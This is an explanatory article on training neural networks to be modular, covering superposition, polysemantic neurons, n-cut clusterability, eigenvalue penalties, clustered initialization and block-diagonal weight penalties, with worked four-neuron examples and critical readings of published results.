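# Training Neural Networks to Be Modular and What It Does to Superposition

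## Neurons, features, superposition and two meanings of "module"

"Modular training" loosely refers to methods that push a neural network's neurons into separate groups as it learns. Some methods reward weights that fall into clusters, and others penalize connections between neurons that sit far apart in some assigned space. Still others make neighbouring neurons behave alike or fix the groups before training begins. The usual motive is interpretability, which means explaining what a trained network computes by examining its parts. A network with separate groups of neurons, each with its own function, should be easier to explain than one in which everything connects to everything. Whether training can produce such groups depends on how networks use their neurons, which is often untidy.

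### Layers, activations and features

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. For every input, each neuron takes on one number, its activation. To compute it, the neuron multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and usually a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The weights between two layers form a table, the weight matrix, with one row for each receiving neuron and one column for each sending neuron. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are.

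The activations of a layer with 50 neurons are 50 numbers, so they can be treated as a point in a 50-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. These axes are called the neuron basis.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, though nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study of very small networks by researchers at Anthropic and Harvard, considers three definitions. It uses the one that defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The researchers concede that this is slightly circular. Their examples include curve detectors and dog-head detectors in image networks, and a male-female direction among the vectors that language models use for words.

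That last example shows the usual assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the layer's activations are the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. A feature's direction need not align with a neuron's axis. But a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the axes special and somewhat encourages features to align with them during training. Word vectors have no such function acting on them, so one can rotate their whole space and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing what the network computes. Their axes therefore have no special meaning.

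Interpretability researchers would like each neuron to represent one feature, because they could then list a network's features by listing its neurons. They could also read the weights. For example, a strong positive weight from a "wheel" neuron to a "car" neuron would mean that wheels count as evidence for cars. Elhage and colleagues add a safety motive, since someone who could list every feature could begin to argue that a network lacks certain behaviours, such as deliberate deception. Some networks come close to this ideal, such as the image classifier InceptionV1, where many neurons in the early layers match clean features. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

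### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature is monosemantic. Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has neurons, along directions that overlap, so it is a property of the layer's features together rather than of a single neuron.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, illustrates the difference between polysemanticity and superposition with two neurons that each represent one feature. If the two feature directions are rotated together by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the directions are still at right angles, so there is no superposition, and rotating them back restores the original without any loss of information. Polysemantic neurons also occur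 in layers with more neurons than features, because random initialization can put two features on the same neuron and some training penalties then keep them there.

Superposition does guarantee polysemantic neurons, because when a network has more features than neurons, some neuron must carry at least two. A network's polysemantic neurons may therefore come from an accident of training or from a shortage of neurons. A method that rearranges neurons might undo an accident without much loss, but it cannot fix a shortage.

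### Two features on one neuron

The smallest example of superposition stores two features in a single neuron. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability $p$ and absent (0) otherwise. The neuron gives the first feature weight +1 and the second weight −1, so its value is $h = f_1 - f_2$. It has no ReLU, because a ReLU would prevent it from taking the value −1. The readout $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ estimates the first feature, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ estimates the second.

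| First feature | Second feature | Neuron holds | Readouts | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | no, both wrong |

The scheme fails only when both features are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. Both readouts are then wrong, so the expected number of errors per input is $2p^2$. Without superposition, the neuron represents only the first feature and the readout for the second always answers "absent", so the expected number of errors per input is $p$. Sharing the neuron therefore makes fewer errors whenever $p$ is below one half. If each feature appears on one input in a hundred, sharing makes an average of two errors in ten thousand inputs, compared with a hundred for the dedicated neuron.

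The ReLUs are necessary because a purely linear readout of the first feature also picks up the second one with a minus sign. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

### What the toy models showed

Elhage and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds arrangements like this one. Their artificial inputs were lists of features, each equal to zero with a set probability (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network compressed the list $x$ into fewer numbers, $h = Wx$, and reconstructed it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$. The loss summed the squared errors on the features, each weighted by an importance the experimenters chose.

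With five features and a two-dimensional $h$, the number of features the network represented depended on sparsity. When features were almost always present, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. A network without the final ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

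The pattern arises because representing another feature lowers the loss, while overlap between features raises it. When features overlap, one active feature also produces a faint false signal for the others (interference). If only one feature is active and its overlap with another is negative, the ReLU sets that false signal to zero, so the interference adds no loss. This is why opposite pairs appear first.

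To isolate the roles of sparsity and importance, Elhage and colleagues returned to a model with two features and one dimension, and varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first. The trained model used the dimension for the first feature only, the second only, or both. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, and calculating the loss for each arrangement directly reproduced them. This abrupt onset gave them some hope that superposition may be entirely absent under some conditions.

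Which features appear together also matters. When two features always occurred together, training put them at right angles if there was room and side by side if there was not. With even less room, it merged them into one. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions. In one larger model, $h$ had ten dimensions and there were twenty features in two sets of ten, with each set always appearing as a whole. The directions within each set were nearly at right angles, so the overlap was between the sets.

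This is a problem for modularity. Splitting those ten dimensions into two blocks of five, one per set, would prevent the low-interference overlap between the sets and force ten features that always co-occur to share five dimensions. If large networks behave like this toy model, the natural grouping by topic is the one in which superposition causes the most interference. That interference might reduce superposition, but the network may just lose features.

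These models had no ReLU on the hidden layer, so their neurons had no special status. Elhage and colleagues then added a ReLU there and trained networks with five neurons on ten features, running a thousand trials at each sparsity level and keeping the best network. When features were present at least half the time, every neuron was monosemantic. When they were present 20% to 50% of the time, three features shared two neurons. Below 4%, a different pair of neurons represented each feature (five neurons make exactly ten pairs), and no neuron was monosemantic. In a harder version, where 40 neurons computed the absolute values of 100 features, neurons also went from monosemantic to polysemantic as features became rarer.

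### Where the theory stands

Much of the work since 2022 is about how wide a layer must be for its features to be readable, which depends on how the features are decoded. Shi and colleagues report that if a single linear map must handle every combination of active features, the number of neurons required grows nearly with the square of the number of features active at once. With a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation, it grows only linearly, apart from a logarithmic factor. Computing new features from overlapping ones takes more neurons than storing them, at least for the families of logical functions that theorists have analysed. Some representations do not have one direction per feature. For example, some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle.

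Superposition can depend on the loss function as well as on sparsity. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs, with two inputs active on average. Under squared error, the network learned only half the functions. When they replaced the square with the fourth power, which punishes large errors more, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each input then used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When they moved one input's activation values onto another input's neurons, the output switched to the second input in every pair they could test. So each input was represented by its own set of neurons, but these sets overlapped, and removing one neuron would affect at least ten functions.

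Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, but according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a real trained network comes from superposition and how much from rotation or accident. For modular training, this is the most important gap in the evidence.

### Ways out, and sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues described three ways to deal with superposition: train networks that lack it, find the feature directions after training, or change the network just enough to make those directions easier to find. Modular training is an example of the first or the third, depending on how well it works.

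In the toy models, a penalty on the total size of the activations easily removed superposition but raised the loss. The researchers expected a large increase in loss for real networks, since a layer with superposition may perform as well as a much wider one without it. They thought networks that switch on only a few blocks of neurons for each input might avoid this problem, because idle neurons then need no computation and there is less reason for features to share neurons. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of that idea. An earlier attempt changed the activation function to one called the softmax linear unit. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, this produced more monosemantic neurons but made the other neurons harder to interpret.

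The main tool for finding directions after training is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the recorded activations of the first. It turns each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions, one for each non-zero number. The original network is unchanged. The experimenter chooses how many directions there are, so that number can't be taken as the number of features. Shi and colleagues also describe autoencoders that split one feature into several or in which a specific feature absorbs a general one. On several standard evaluations, autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones.

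### Modules in the weights, modules in the function

"Module" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A structural module is a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest, identified from the weights alone. A functional module is a group of neurons whose removal impairs one function and leaves the others intact.

Researchers look for structural modules by measuring how well the weights divide into groups with little weight between them. This property is called clusterability, though two different formulas go by that name. Pruning often helps by deleting weights that matter little, typically the smallest, during or after training. This leaves a sparser network in which groups may be easier to see.

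Researchers test for functional modules by ablation, which means switching off part of the network, usually by setting its activations to zero, and seeing what fails. Results depend on the network's size. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on a neuron that responds to French text. Switching it off raised the loss by 8% in a language model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, presumably because other neurons in the larger model did most of the same processing.

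Four neurons are enough to show that either kind of module can exist without the other. Suppose neurons A and B form one layer, C and D form the next, and the network must output the two non-negative numbers, $x$ and $y$, that it receives as input.

First, connect A only to C and B only to D, each with weight 1. The weight matrix is block-diagonal, meaning that its only non-zero entries connect neurons of the same group, so {A, C} and {B, D} are perfect structural modules. Now let A receive $x + 2y$ and B receive $2x + y$. The output recovers $x$ as $(2D - C)/3$ and $y$ as $(2C - D)/3$. Switch off A and C, with $x = y = 1$, and the network reports 2 and −1. Both answers are wrong, and the same happens with the other pair. Neither group has a function of its own. (Anyone who also counted the weights leading into A and B would see the mixing at once, so a verdict of "modular" depends on which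 weights one counts.)

For the reverse case, suppose A receives only $x$, B receives only $y$, and $x$ and $y$ are never non-zero on the same input. The weights from A to C and from B to D are still 1, but the weights from A to D and from B to C are now −5. The output reads $x$ from C and $y$ from D. Switching off A and C removes $x$ from the output and leaves $y$ unchanged, so {A, C} is a clean functional module. But the weights largest in magnitude join A to D and B to C, so a method that grouped neurons by weight magnitude would pick {A, D}, and switching off that pair removes both $x$ and $y$ from the output.

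A function may also occupy a direction spread across many neurons, in which case no choice of neurons to switch off will isolate it.

### Three possible outcomes

Modular training acts on weights, or on the similarity of neurons, in the hope that features that work together will end up in the same group of neurons. An interpreter could then study one small group at a time, and there could be far fewer weights to study. For example, two fully connected layers of 100 neurons have 10,000 weights between them, but would have only 1,000 if they were divided into ten separate groups with ten neurons from each layer.

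Ideally, the features align with the modules. Each group of neurons holds its own features, few enough that its neurons can be read one by one, and switching the group off removes those features and little else. Training may fall short of this in two ways. First, each group may have its own features but more of them than it has neurons. This is within-module superposition, and it can occur even in a small group, as the earlier example of five features in two dimensions shows. The interpreter then has less to search but still cannot read single neurons. Second, the weights may divide neatly while every function still runs through every group, as in the first four-neuron network.

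Ablation can expose that last case, because switching off any one group will damage everything. The other two are harder to tell apart, because doing so requires counting the features inside a group. That takes either artificial data whose features are known in advance or a sparse autoencoder, which has its own faults.

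## Training the weights to fall into clusters

One way to get structural modules is to score how well a network's weights divide into groups, then train the network to improve the score. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) tried this on small image classifiers in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. An earlier version of the paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), measured the clusters that ordinary training produces and left open whether one could train for them directly.

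### The normalized cut

The method first turns the network into a graph. Each neuron is a point, including the input pixels and the outputs. An edge joins each pair of neurons in adjacent layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. The graph ignores signs and biases, so weights of −5 and +5 give equally strong edges, and a neuron whose bias keeps it at zero on every input is treated like any other.

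Let $A_{ij}$ be the strength of the edge between neurons $i$ and $j$. A neuron's degree $d_i$ is the total strength of its edges, and the volume of a group, $\mathrm{vol}(X)$, is the sum of its neurons' degrees. $W(X,\bar X)$ is the total strength of the edges that lead out of the group. For a division into $k$ groups, the normalized cut, or n-cut, is

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

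Each term is the fraction of a group's edge weight that leaves the group, so a low n-cut means the groups are well separated. Dividing by the volume avoids rewarding a split that isolates one weakly connected neuron, because all of that neuron's edge weight leaves its group and its term is 1, the maximum.

The n-cut can also be read as a probability. Suppose we pick one of the $k$ groups at random, then pick one of the edges attached to its neurons with probability proportional to its weight, counting edges inside the group twice because both their ends are there. The probability that this edge leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by $k$. Filan and colleagues used 12 groups, so an n-cut of 9 means that, on average, three-quarters of a group's edge weight leads to other groups. Random groups would have an n-cut of about 11. The fully connected networks in their main experiments had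 n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 before training.

This score can favor groups that don't match a network's functions, as it does for the second four-neuron network of the previous section. The weights there are 1 from A to C and from B to D, and −5 from A to D and from B to C, so every neuron has degree 6. The groups {A, D} and {B, C} each have volume 12, and connections with total absolute weight 2 leave each group, which gives an n-cut of 2/12 + 2/12 = 1/3. For {A, C} and {B, D}, the groups that match the network's two functions, the total leaving each group is 10 and the n-cut is 5/3.

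### Clusters and shuffled copies

No efficient method is known for finding the division with the lowest n-cut in a large graph, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering. It starts with the graph's Laplacian, $L = D - A$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the neurons' degrees. Dividing each row by the neuron's degree gives the normalized Laplacian, $D^{-1}L$. The algorithm finds the 12 eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor.) Each eigenvector has one entry per neuron, so each neuron has 12 coordinates, and a standard algorithm groups neurons whose coordinates are close together. The n-cut of that grouping is the network's score, and Filan and colleagues call a network with a lower score more clusterable in absolute terms.

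A low n-cut can come from uneven weights alone. If a few weights are large and the rest are near zero, some division will avoid cutting most of the large ones, wherever they are. To control for this, Filan and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and clustered the result, 50 times per network. A network is clusterable in relative terms if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled copies, which means training has arranged the weights into clusters.

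A network's n-cut can fall even as the network becomes less clustered relative to its shuffled copies. With ordinary training on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons averaged an n-cut of 10.02, against 10.17 for its shuffled copies. After pruning had removed 90% of the weights, the figures were 8.88 and 9.18, so most of the drop came from having fewer weights and only a small part from their arrangement. Training with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, widened the gap to 8.35 against 9.25. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights (an L1 penalty) lowered the n-cut of unpruned networks to 9.06, but their shuffled copies averaged 6.50.

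Other checks support the idea that training arranges the weights to some extent. Pruned networks that could not learn random images with random labels were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies, but networks that memorized 3,000 such images were more clusterable than theirs. The results were similar with 4, 7 or 10 clusters, but with two clusters no network was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies. The score can also be misleading under an L2 penalty, which penalizes squared weights. It sometimes came out near zero because a few neurons had become almost detached from the rest, so Filan and colleagues discarded those networks and retrained.

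### A penalty on eigenvalues

The n-cut is awkward to train on directly because it depends on a discrete choice of groups, so Filan and colleagues penalized eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian instead. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero. If the graph consists of $k$ pieces with no edges between them, the $k$ smallest eigenvalues are all zero, and if the pieces are almost separate, those eigenvalues are close to zero.

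The second eigenvalue shows why. It is the smallest possible value of

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{edges}} A_{ij}(y_i-y_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i y_i^2}$$

over all ways of giving each neuron a number $y_i$ such that $\sum_i d_i y_i = 0$. The top of the fraction charges for edges between neurons with different numbers. The condition on the sum rules out giving every neuron the same number. The fraction can therefore be small only if the neurons split into two sets, one with positive numbers and one with negative, that have little weight between them. In the four-neuron network, the best choice gives +1 to A and D and −1 to B and C, and the eigenvalue is 1/3, the same as the n-cut.

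In larger graphs the two quantities differ, but the Cheeger inequalities use the second eigenvalue $\lambda_2$ to bound how easily the graph can be cut. Let $h$ be the smallest fraction of a group's edge weight that leaves the group, taken over all groups with at most half the total volume. Then $\lambda_2/2 \le h \le \sqrt{2\lambda_2}$, so pushing $\lambda_2$ towards zero guarantees a cut that removes only a small fraction of some group's edge weight. Lee, Gharan and Trevisan extended this kind of bound to more than two groups in 2014, which is why it makes sense to penalize later eigenvalues as well.

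Training also needs to know how each weight affects an eigenvalue. The normalized Laplacian has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix $I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$. When a symmetric matrix has distinct eigenvalues, the derivative of one of them with respect to the matrix is $uu^{\top}$, where $u$ is its eigenvector scaled to length 1. The chain rule carries this back to the weights. For a single edge, with $y = D^{-1/2}u$, the result simplifies to

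$$\frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial A_{ij}} = (y_i-y_j)^2-\lambda\,(y_i^2+y_j^2)$$

When $\lambda$ is small, this is positive for edges between neurons with very different numbers and slightly negative for edges between neurons with similar ones. Gradient descent therefore weakens connections between the emerging groups and strengthens those within them. The groups follow from the eigenvectors of the current weights, so nobody chooses them in advance. A later paper, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025), tests a modified version of this clustering on trained layers but proposes its own clusterability measure and penalty.

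The penalty does not depend on whether a weight is useful. In the four-neuron network, it would shrink the weights from A to C and from B to D, even though they carry $x$ and $y$ to the output. Only the ordinary loss would counteract this.

In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant does not change what the network computes. This rescaling can lower the n-cut without making the network more modular. To prevent this, Filan and colleagues rescaled each hidden neuron after every training step so that the vector of its incoming weights and bias had length $\sqrt{2}$.

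### What the penalty achieved

They tested the penalty on a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, which classified MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. They used a small network because finding the eigenvalues seemed to take too much computation for anything larger, although they discovered just before publication that a coding problem had caused most of that computation. They trained ten networks with a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues and ten without, and measured each before and after pruning.

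| Penalty | Pruned | Mean n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffled copies | Runs that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 |
| yes | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 |
| no | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 |
| yes | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 |

Without pruning, the penalty lowered the networks' n-cut by about 1.1 but lowered their shuffled copies' n-cut by about 1.9. So it made the weights more uneven, and shuffling those weights gave better clusters, on average, than their trained arrangement. The networks became more clusterable in absolute terms but less clusterable relative to their shuffled copies.

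With pruning, the penalty did improve the arrangement of the weights. The gap between the networks and their shuffled copies grew from 0.32 to 0.80, and the number of runs that beat all their shuffled copies rose from four to seven. But about 70% of the drop in n-cut also appeared in the shuffled copies.

Filan and colleagues describe the penalized networks as "more clusterable both in absolute and relative terms", and Filan repeats the claim in his doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024). Their figures support it only for the pruned networks, which also lost nearly four percentage points of test accuracy.

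The n-cut may understate the penalty's effect on the unpruned networks, because the second to fourth eigenvalues concern divisions into at most four parts, while the n-cut used twelve. Suppose the penalty worked perfectly and split a network into four equal blocks with no weights between them. If the weights inside each block had no further structure, each block would contain three of the twelve clusters, and two-thirds of each cluster's weight would lead to the other two clusters in its block. The n-cut would still be about 8. A four-way cut might have shown more of the penalty's effect, but Filan and colleagues did not report one for these networks.

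### Starting from clustered weights

The other method takes less computation because it changes only the initial weights. After the usual random initialization, it gives each hidden neuron one of $c$ tags at random. It then multiplies weights between neurons with different tags by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and weights between neurons with the same tag by $1+(1-\beta)(c-1)$, which keeps the average absolute weight the same. With ten tags and $\beta = 0.6$, the values used for fully connected networks, same-tag weights grow by a factor of 4.6. On average, they then make up 46% of the total absolute weight between hidden layers at the start of training, compared with 10% without the change.

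For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, the graph is slightly different. Each point is a channel, meaning the output of one filter, and the strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute weights in the piece of filter that joins two channels. Filan and colleagues ran five networks in each condition. The MNIST results were:

| Network | Pruned | n-cut, ordinary start | n-cut, clustered start | Shuffled copies of the clustered-start networks | Clustered-start runs that beat all 50 copies |
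|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | no | 10.02 | 8.72 | 10.07 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected | yes | 8.88 | 5.75 | 9.20 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional | no | 10.69 | 10.53 | 10.66 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional | yes | 10.46 | 10.15 | 10.00 | 0 of 5 |

The effect was large in the fully connected networks. It came from how the weights were arranged, because shuffled copies of these networks scored about the same as shuffled copies of ordinary networks. After pruning, just under half of the connection weight of a typical cluster led outside the cluster, compared with about three-quarters in networks with ordinary initialization. The results were nearly as strong on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

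The small convolutional networks barely changed. In VGG, a larger convolutional design trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, no run was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies, with or without pruning. Filan and colleagues concede that they failed to induce clusterability in convolutional networks. However, they also gave these networks a weaker initial push toward clusters. With $\beta = 0.8$, same-tag weights make up only 28% of the initial weight between hidden layers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the convolutional design.

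The tags are random, so nothing connects a group to a particular function at the start. Any specialization would have to develop during training.

### What the clusters compute

In neither the main text nor the appendices do Filan and colleagues report switching off a cluster in the networks they trained to be clusterable, or checking what its neurons respond to. The existing evidence on what clusters do comes from networks trained with neither a clusterability penalty nor a clustered initialization.

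Some experiments tested whether tasks with separate parts produce separate clusters. In one, the network saw two digits side by side and had to output the last digit of their sum, so it could process the two halves separately before combining them. After pruning, these networks had an n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffled copies. The gap was much smaller, 8.92 against 9.04, when the two digits always matched and the network only had to name them. Another experiment used two kinds of input. If clusters came from different regions handling different kinds of input, a network trained on a mixture of digits and images of vertical lines should have been more clusterable than a network trained on either alone, but its n-cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits.

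In the 2020 version, the researchers divided a pruned network trained on Fashion-MNIST with dropout into ten clusters, then disabled each cluster's neurons one layer at a time. They compared each drop in accuracy with the drops from disabling 100 random sets of the same number of neurons in the same layer. Disabling some parts of clusters lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point and by more than disabling any of the random sets did, but many parts were too small to matter or had little effect. In their discussion of wider impact, the researchers wrote that the paper gave "almost no understanding" of what specific modules do.

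Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) followed this up in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* with a larger study of image classifiers that had not been trained to be modular. They clustered the neurons in two ways, using either the weights or the correlations between activations. They again compared each cluster's neurons within a single layer with random sets of neurons, testing whether removing the cluster's neurons hurt accuracy more and whether those neurons responded to related things.

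Highly important clusters turned up more often than chance would predict, but the typical cluster was not always more important than a random set. In the fully connected MNIST network, removing a cluster based on weights across the whole network did roughly a quarter more damage on average than removing a random set, but in the CIFAR-10 network it did less.

To test whether neurons in a cluster respond to related things, Hod and colleagues optimized an image to excite the whole cluster at once. In most of the networks, a single image could excite a cluster more strongly than a random set of neurons. In a large network trained on ImageNet, a standard photo dataset, weight-based clusters responded around 10 to 15% more strongly. In the CIFAR-10 network, clusters formed from correlated activations responded about twice as strongly as random sets, which is unsurprising because their neurons were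 chosen for being active together.

The clusters showed little sign of specializing by class. If a cluster had handled one class of image, removing it should have hurt that class much more than the others. In all the networks in the main experiments, the damage was on average spread more evenly across classes than when random sets were removed. In extra CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout or an L2 penalty, most ways of forming the clusters gave slightly less even damage than random sets. Filan's thesis also concludes that the clusters do not seem to specialize in inputs with particular labels.

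The clearest match between a cluster and a function appears in an appendix illustration of networks trained to add two digits placed side by side. Hod and colleagues clustered the first-layer neurons and visualized which pixels each cluster responded to. Almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the image. This is a functional division of a sort, but the task was built to have two halves, and the first layer is the closest to the pixels.

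Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, brought the two lines of work together and reported that image classifiers up to ImageNet scale are often both clusterable and specialized. Their specialization tests provide little evidence about superposition, because none of them counts the features inside a cluster. An image optimized to excite a whole cluster can contain several features at once, so a strong response could come from a cluster whose neurons share one feature or from one that holds many features in superposition. Hod and colleagues also acknowledge that clustering tends to group redundant neurons, and redundancy alone would make a cluster look coherent. They argue that redundancy can't explain everything, partly because networks trained without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should have less redundancy, still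 had important and coherent clusters.

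## Penalising weights between groups chosen in advance

The eigenvalue penalty lets groups emerge from the weights. A simpler approach is to choose the groups of neurons in advance and penalise every weight that joins neurons from different groups. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues tried this in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) on small image classifiers, a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) and several pretrained language models. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, but the current version concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected".

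### The share of squared weight inside groups

The measure applies to one weight matrix at a time. Each receiving neuron (a row) and each sending neuron (a column) belongs to one of $k$ groups. Clusterability, in this paper's sense, is the share of the squared weight that joins neurons of the same group:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same group}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

If $C=1$, the matrix is block-diagonal. For a small example, take two sending and two receiving neurons, and let the first of each form one group and the second of each form another:

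$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The squared weights inside the groups add up to $9+1=10$ and all the squared weights to 12, so $C$ is 0.83. The same share computed from absolute values, which the n-cut uses, would be 4/6, or 0.67. Golechha and colleagues squared the weights so that large weights between groups would be penalised disproportionately. They adapted the idea from community structure, an older measure for unweighted graphs. That measure subtracts the number of edges expected by chance, but $C$ does not, so a value of $C$ means little until it is compared with the value expected by chance, which is $1/k$ for $k$ equal groups chosen without regard to the weights.

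The first section described two four-neuron networks. In the first, A connects only to C and B only to D, so $C=1$ for the groups {A, C} and {B, D}, even though both groups carry a mixture of $x$ and $y$. In the second, the same groups match the network's two functions exactly, but $C$ is only 2/52, because the weights of −5 run between them. The penalty would help in the second network by removing these weights, which C and D don't need to give the right outputs because $x$ and $y$ never occur together. The eigenvalue penalty would instead shrink the two weights that carry $x$ and $y$. Fixing the groups in advance is therefore an advantage if they are the right groups.

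### How clustered ordinary networks are

Golechha and colleagues first measured $C$ in networks trained on the ordinary loss alone. There are too many possible divisions to try all of them, so they adapted the spectral clustering of Filan and colleagues to a single matrix. One version treats neurons as similar if a strong weight joins them. The other uses the gradients during training, on the theory that weights that change together probably belong to the same circuit.

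$C$ was about 0.6 for two groups in a CIFAR-10 classifier, where chance is 0.5, and it fell as the number of groups rose. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, it was 0.60 for two groups and 0.24 for four, where chance is 0.25. Golechha and colleagues concluded that the clusters in ordinary networks are "highly enmeshed".

The 0.6 is hard to interpret, though. The chance level of $1/k$ assumes equal groups, but the clustering algorithm doesn't force groups to be equal. If it put 72% of the neurons on each side into one group and 28% into the other, a matrix with no structure would score $0.72^2+0.28^2$, or about 0.6. The score could also be too low, because the algorithm as printed clusters the rows and columns separately and has no step that matches row groups with column groups. With arbitrary matching, even a well-clustered matrix could score near chance. Still, the n-cuts that Filan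 and colleagues measured in unpruned networks were only slightly better than those of random groups, so weak clustering is plausible.

### A soft block-diagonal constraint

Training maximizes $C$ alongside the usual objective:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}-\lambda\sum_u C_u$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification and for predicting words, and the sum runs over the matrices the experimenters want to divide. A second equation in the paper has a plus sign, which would penalize clusterability, so the minus sign must be intended. The main text gives $\lambda=40$, and a table of settings gives 20. Both values are large compared with the cross-entropy, which is about 2.3 for a network that guesses at random among ten classes. With $\lambda=40$, raising $C$ from 0.25 to 1 lowers the loss by 30.

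Differentiating $C$ shows what the penalty does to each weight. If $T$ is the total squared weight of the matrix, then

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial W_{ij}}=\begin{cases}\;\;\,2(1-C)\,W_{ij}/T & \text{inside a group}\\[2pt] -2C\,W_{ij}/T & \text{between groups}\end{cases}$$

Both expressions are proportional to the weight itself. Under plain gradient descent, every step therefore shrinks all the between-group weights by the same percentage and enlarges all the within-group weights by another percentage. With four groups and $C$ near 0.25, the enlargement is three times as fast as the shrinkage. As $C$ approaches 1, nearly all the pressure falls on the weights between groups, and the penalty behaves like an L2 penalty on those weights alone. They approach zero without quite reaching it, which is why this amounts to a soft version of a block-diagonal matrix. (The experiments used Adam, an optimizer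 that rescales the step for each weight, so the percentages would differ in practice.)

Golechha and colleagues tried starting from the groups that the gradient-based clustering found, but the small initial advantage disappeared during training. So they chose arbitrary groups of equal size, each made up of adjacent neurons. In a layer of 64 neurons with four groups, neurons 1 to 16 form the first group, 17 to 32 the second, and so on. The number of groups, four, was also arbitrary. Training on the ordinary loss for some steps before adding the penalty made no difference.

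Arbitrary groups do no harm in a network that starts from random weights. The order of the neurons means nothing before training, so any division into equal groups is as good as any other, and the network can learn functions that fit the groups. In pretrained language models, the neurons already work together in ways that the groups ignore. The penalised matrices in these models map between layers of ordinary neurons and the vector of activations that all the layers share. The axes of that vector, like those of word vectors, have no special meaning, so dividing its coordinates into four blocks splits the space arbitrarily.

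The penalty nevertheless raised $C$ quickly. In Pythia-70M, two passes through the training data took it from 0.24 to 0.97 with four groups, and from 0.12 to 0.95 with eight. These values overstate the separation, because squaring the weights makes many small ones contribute very little to the total. With four equal groups, three-quarters of the weights lie between groups, and at $C=0.97$ a typical between-group weight is still about a tenth the size of a typical within-group one. If the two sets of weights have similarly shaped distributions, the between-group weights still make up about a quarter of the total absolute weight.

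### Raising C without changing the function

The rescaling that can lower the n-cut of a ReLU network without changing its output can also raise $C$. In the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), multiplying the first row by 10 gives rows (30, 10) and (1, 1). If the first receiving neuron's output weights are divided by 10, the network's output stays the same, but $C$ rises from 0.83 to $901/1002$, or 0.90.

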